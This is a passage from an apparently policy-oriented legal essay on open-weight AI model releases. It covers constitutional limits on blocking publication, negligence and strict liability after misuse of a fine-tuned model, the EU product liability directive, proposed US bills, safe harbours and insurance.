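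Under the test in *Junger*, the government would have to show that the harm is real and that the restriction would directly reduce it. This makes marginal risk a constitutional issue as well as a policy one. If a comparable Chinese model is already available, banning publication of an American one may do little to reduce the danger. The government would have a much stronger case for restricting the first open model with a serious new capability, if test results supported that case.

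If the United States restricted downloads of Chinese models, Moonshot probably could not claim First Amendment rights itself, because it is a foreign company operating abroad. But in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive foreign political publications. An American researcher who wanted the weights of Moonshot's K3 could try to argue that this right extends to models.

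### How a licensing scheme might survive

Even if the government may sometimes stop a release, it must use a fair procedure. The *Bernstein* panel rejected the encryption rules largely because officials had almost unlimited discretion, applicants had no firm final deadline, and nobody could ask a court to review a refusal. The panel relied on *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case in which the Supreme Court required that a censor decide quickly, that the censor go to court and prove its case, and that the court review the decision promptly.

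A law for model weights could meet these requirements by listing the capabilities that justify a refusal, such as substantial help with a biological weapon, and setting a short deadline for testing. The assessment of K3 took a week, so a deadline of a few weeks looks feasible for hacking tests. Biological tests may take longer. If officials missed the deadline or could not persuade a judge, the developer could publish the weights.

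The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders meet only some of these standards. Officials must find an imminent catastrophic risk before issuing one, which leaves them much less discretion than they had over encryption. But a company planning to publish weights could argue that the long wait for full judicial review is unconstitutional.

Fast review also creates a safety risk, because a judge who wrongly allows a release cannot bring the weights back, whereas a wrongful block can be lifted a month later with the loss of a month's public access to the model. Congress could let a court extend a short pause when test results show a serious danger but the evidence is incomplete. The government would still have to persuade a judge each time and might have to reveal sensitive test results to do so, at least in a closed hearing.

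## Who pays when a released model causes harm

A government that doesn't stop a release can still make somebody pay for the harm that follows. A developer that expects to pay has a reason to be careful even if no official examines its model. When the weights are published, though, the person who does the harm may have no money, and the victims then have to look for someone else to sue.

Suppose a developer publishes a capable model for free. A small firm fine-tunes it for security testers so that it no longer refuses hacking requests, then publishes the new version. A criminal uses that version to shut down a hospital's computers. The attack costs the hospital $20 million in repairs and lost income, and a patient dies because staff cannot open her records. The police catch the attacker, who cannot pay. The hospital and the patient's family can still sue the firm that modified the model, or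 the original developer. Their chances depend on which kind of liability applies.

### Negligence and the attacker's crime

In a negligence case, the family must show that the developer owed the patient a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused her death. SB 1047 would have written a similar duty into California statute. Causation is likely to be the hardest to prove, because if the attacker could easily have done the same with another open model, the developer can argue that its carelessness made no difference. The marginal risk of a release is therefore relevant in court as well as in policy.

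The family must also show proximate cause, meaning that the carelessness and the death are connected closely enough for the developer to be responsible. Traditionally, someone else's deliberate crime breaks that connection, but American courts make an exception when the risk of that crime is what made the conduct careless. For example, a landlord who leaves the lock on an apartment building's front door broken may have to compensate a tenant attacked by an intruder, because the lock was there to keep intruders out.

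The family would argue that misuse by hackers is just as predictable. The developer may have warned of it in its own safety report, and tests have shown how easily users can remove an open model's refusals. But foreseeability alone does not make a developer careless, just as a knife maker who can foresee stabbings is not careless for selling knives. The family still has to identify a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken. It has a better case against the firm that removed the refusals on purpose, although that firm can reply that security testers need a model that does not refuse their requests.

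Nobel and colleagues find that these rules can reward the wrong kind of openness. A developer that gives up control of its weights can argue that it did not proximately cause what strangers did with them, and that it could not have built safeguards that nobody can remove. Open-source licences almost always disclaim liability, and American courts generally do not award damages for purely financial losses. The last rule could bar much of the hospital's claim. The disclaimer should matter less for the patient's family, since the patient never accepted the licence.

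Publishing safety tests and internal records gives victims evidence to use in court. A developer might therefore reduce its legal risk by publishing the weights and keeping the test results private, which is the opposite of what most safety advocates want.

### Defective products and strict liability

Under strict liability, a defendant may have to pay even if it was careful. Product liability is a limited form of strict liability, because the victim must show that the product was defective. American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) cites *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims against a chatbot company to proceed in 2025.

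To decide whether a design is faulty, many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative would have prevented the harm, which revives much of the argument about care. The hospital attacker's model did what he asked, so the family would have to describe a safer model that remained useful to everyone else. That is difficult for hacking, which depends on ordinary programming skills. The developer can also argue that the attacker used a modified version of the model it published. The firm that modified the model cannot make that argument, but product liability might not apply if it gave its version away as a hobby project, because the rules mainly cover commercial suppliers.

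A stronger form of strict liability applies to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. The victim doesn't have to prove carelessness or a defect. Courts mostly reserve this rule for uncommon activities that remain very dangerous no matter how much care people take. Publishing a model that could help kill thousands of people might be dangerous enough to qualify, but open release is harder to call uncommon because so many developers and businesses rely on it.

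### Passing on the cost

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand described negligence as failing to take a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented.

The following numbers are invented. A developer's model has a 2 per cent chance of enabling an attack that does $500 million of harm. Filtering the training data would cost $3 million and reduce the chance to 0.5 per cent. The expected harm is

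- without filtering, 0.02 × $500 million = $10 million;
- with filtering, 0.005 × $500 million = $2.5 million.

Filtering costs $3 million and prevents $7.5 million of expected harm, so a developer that skips it is careless. Suppose publishing the model is worth $4 million to the developer, through reputation and recruitment, and $40 million to its users. If courts apply each rule perfectly, the developer's calculation is as follows.

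| Rule | Gain from publishing | Filtering | Expected damages | Developer's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $4 million | −$3 million | None, because it was careful | +$1 million: publishes |
| Strict liability | $4 million | −$3 million | −$2.5 million | −$1.5 million: keeps the model private |

Both rules give the developer a reason to filter if it publishes. But strict liability stops a release that would have left society $38.5 million better off, because the developer pays for all the harm and receives only a small part of the benefit.

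Suppose the model is more dangerous, with $60 million of expected harm even after filtering. Publishing it would leave society $19 million worse off. Strict liability deters this release too, this time correctly. Under negligence, if the court asked only whether the developer had filtered the data, the developer could publish and still come out $1 million ahead. The court could treat publication itself as careless, but it would have to weigh all the benefits of an open release against its dangers, which is hard for a jury.

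A company that hosts the first model can deal with strict liability more easily. If it has 500,000 customers and the same $2.5 million of expected damages, it can cover the damages by charging each customer $5 more a year. A publisher that releases its model for free has no price to raise, and if it started charging, anyone with an open licence could give copies away.

Some publishers of free models earn money from other products. Z.ai sells a hosted service and Nvidia sells chips, so each could treat liability as a cost of attracting customers. Universities and volunteers usually cannot. Nobel and colleagues share Jeremy Howard's worry that liability would favour large companies, because small projects lack the reserves or insurance to survive a lawsuit. Safety advocates can reply that without liability, victims are in effect subsidising the free model. If the benefits of open models outweigh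 the harm they do, a government could compensate victims or help publishers buy insurance.

### The European directive

The EU has extended strict product liability to software, including AI systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Member states must put it into national law by that date, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Models released earlier, such as Kimi K3, remain under rules from 1985, which left it unclear whether software was a product.

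A victim must prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect or the link once the victim shows it is likely, though the defendant can rebut the presumption.

The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Uploading such software to a public repository is not commercial by itself, but a free product can still be commercial. A university that publishes a model for research is very probably excluded, while a company that publishes one to attract customers to its paid service may be covered. If both the developer and the modifier in the hospital case qualify for the exclusion, the family cannot claim against either under the directive.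 Member states may set up compensation schemes for victims who have nobody to claim from, preferably without using public revenue.

Liability applies again when a firm builds the free model into a product that it sells. If a firm puts a university's model into software that recommends drug doses, and a defect in the model injures a patient, the firm is liable rather than the university. This solves much of the pricing problem, because the firm can test the model and include the remaining risk in its price. It doesn't help against an attacker who downloads the model directly.

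If the developer is commercial, its liability may also depend on whether the fine-tuning was within its control. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, becomes the manufacturer of the new version. However, the directive treats a modification as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorised it, and an open licence authorises everyone to modify the model. A literal reading could therefore leave the original developer liable for defects that strangers introduce. Courts may resist that reading, since a developer does not control strangers in any ordinary sense.

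The attacker's crime would not reduce the developer's liability if the model was defective. The directive's example is a third party who exploits a security flaw in a product, such as a hacker who takes over somebody's AI assistant. The hospital's attacker used the model as a tool and did not need a flaw. The directive describes reasonably foreseeable use as the result of lawful and predictable behaviour, and his use was criminal, so the family would struggle to show that the model was defective.

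The hospital could not claim its $20 million in any event, because the directive lets only individuals claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of non-professional data. The directive also does not cover discrimination, so a loan applicant rejected by a biased model would have to claim under another law.

### The American bills

The US Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill by Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would create federal product liability for AI. Individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue a developer over careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product. A developer would be strictly liable for a defect that made its system unreasonably dangerous, including when someone misused the system in a way the developer could reasonably foresee. The bill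 counts financial and reputational injury as harm, but it does not list companies among those who may sue, so a hospital, for example, probably could not recover its losses.

The bill covers "distribution" as well as sale and has no open-source exemption. It would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit liability, which threatens the disclaimers in most open licences. To prove a careless design, the family would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative existed. The bill counts the choice of training data as part of the design, so the family could argue that the developer should have filtered the data. It would be harder to argue that the developer should have kept the weights private, because the bill's definition of design does not mention how a developer releases a model.

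A developer is not strictly liable for harm caused solely by a "substantial modification", but that term covers only changes the developer did not authorise or reasonably anticipate. A permissive licence authorises fine-tuning in advance, and developers now expect some users to remove a model's refusals. The original developer might therefore lack this defence. The firm that modified the model could still be liable as the developer of its own version.

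Victims could sue a business that uses an open model as if it had developed the model, if the actual developer is insolvent or beyond the reach of American courts. A company whose customer service runs on a Chinese model might therefore be liable for that model's defects. Foreign developers would have to appoint an agent in the United States before making a system available there, but a laboratory that only uploads weights and earns nothing from American users would have little to lose by ignoring the requirement. In the hospital case, the deployer is the attacker, so the right to sue the deployer does not help the victims.

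Hawley's second bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, is narrower. He and Democrat Chris Murphy announced it on 1 October 2026, after the Hugging Face intrusion. Current federal hacking law generally requires intent, according to Dickinson Wright, and intent is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack but did not implement reasonable safeguards. It would make operators liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage. Murphy says the heads of AI companies could go to prison.

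The firm that removed the refusals would face the most legal risk, if a modifier counts as a developer and the model counts as an agent. The original developer's risk would depend on what "reasonable safeguards" means for published weights. The developer is probably safe if trained refusals are enough, but if safeguards must survive fine-tuning, few developers could publish a model that is good at hacking. The risk of prison would also deter them more than the risk of damages, because nobody can insure against a prison sentence.

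Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would likewise let victims sue developers and operators over hacking by AI agents, according to Crowell & Moring.

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report from September that Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were leading Senate talks on an AI bill. The draft would impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design the models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not published a text or agreed how much power the government should have.

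| Proposal | Developers | Modifiers | Deployers | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Liable for carelessness; strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous defects | Liable as developers after a substantial modification | Liable for intentional misuse; stand in for an unreachable or insolvent developer | Covered, even if free |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Liable for lacking reasonable safeguards against known or knowable hacking ability | Depends on whether they count as developers | Liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage | Depends on whether removable safeguards are enough |
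| CLAIM Act | Victims could sue over hacking | Depends on whether they count as developers | Victims could sue operators over hacking | Depends on whether a bare model counts as an agent |
| Senate draft | Duty to design against catastrophic risks | No separate rule reported | No separate rule reported | Government could block a release beforehand |

The Senate draft would also override state AI laws. If the final text overrode state negligence claims as well, and did not let victims enforce the new duty themselves, the patient's family could have fewer rights than it has now. The AI LEAD Act avoids this by allowing states to give victims stronger protections.

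### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from some lawsuits if it meets a stated standard. Colorado's 2024 act included one, and California's SB 813, as first introduced in 2025, proposed a broader one. Private bodies approved by the state attorney general would have certified AI models, and developers of certified models would have had a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage.

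Protection from lawsuits in exchange for certification appeals to developers that release models for free because it makes their liability more certain. In the invented example, protection from the $2.5 million of expected damages turns the developer's loss back into a gain, so it publishes the beneficial model. The harm still happens, however, and the victims bear it unless someone else compensates them. The exchange makes sense only if certification prevents more harm than the threat of lawsuits would have. Certifiers that compete for developers' business may be tempted to set easy standards.

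A certificate for an open model should depend on tests of deliberately retrained versions, like the tests OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, rather than on how often the original model refuses dangerous requests. Anyone who modifies the model should need a separate certificate.

Nobel and colleagues suggest safe harbours for developers who disclose the information others need to audit and improve a model. A developer would have less reason to hide its test results if victims could not use its published safety report against it. But that report may be a victim's best evidence that the developer knew of the danger. A compromise would be to protect prompt publication while still letting victims sue over a danger that the developer found and ignored. ARI's *AI Liability Report* (2025) calls for more research into combining approaches to liability for AI agents.

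Neither the EU directive nor the AI LEAD Act leaves much room to protect companies from liability. The directive bars European governments from limiting a company's liability to victims, even by capping it. Under the American bill, complying with a safety regulation can count in a developer's favour, but the system may still be found defective. If the developer breaks the regulation, the system is considered defective with respect to the risks that regulation addresses.

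### Damages instead of permission

Supporters of liability think it can replace much of a licensing system. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *One Pager AI LEAD Act* emphasises that the bill does not prescribe how companies must develop AI. A developer usually knows its own model better than an official does, and having to pay for harm gives it a reason to look for the cheapest effective precaution. Liability can also cover small laboratories and those who modify models, even when they fall below every computing threshold. It also lets anyone publish a model without permission, which should appeal to open-source advocates.

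Hawley argues that AI companies should follow the principle "if you break it, you pay for it" and objects to letting them help write the regulations, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed the White House's "morally binding" safety pledge as unenforceable; a court judgment, by contrast, can be enforced.

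Lawsuits can still result in a requirement for prior approval. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, asking a court to bar the company from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party, according to Dickinson Wright. If the court agreed, it would impose on OpenAI something like a licence requirement that no legislature had debated.

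The main objection to relying on damages is that they come too late for a catastrophe, because no payment can bring back the dead. They also deter a company only up to the amount it can pay. If the developer in the invented example had assets of just $5 million, its own expected loss would be 2 per cent of that, or $100,000, without filtering and $25,000 with it. Filtering would save the developer $75,000 but cost it $3 million, so it would have no financial reason to filter, although filtering would prevent $7.5 million of expected harm. The same limit applies to a company worth a trillion dollars if its model could help to start a pandemic that costs $10 trillion.

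A lawsuit also does less to prevent the next attack when the weights are public. Even if the developer in the hospital case pays the family in full, other criminals will still have the copy the modifier published.

Courts could deter developers more strongly by awarding extra damages for smaller accidents that might have been much worse, but this works only if a smaller accident happens before a catastrophe. A legislature could instead require developers to carry insurance before they release a very capable model. That would provide money for victims and give insurers a reason to charge careless developers more. But insurers may refuse to cover a catastrophe whose probability they cannot estimate, and no insurer could pay for the worst ones. Insurers that did offer cover would probably want to test a model before its weights became public, so developers of the most dangerous models could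 face much the same tests to get insurance as they would to get a licence.
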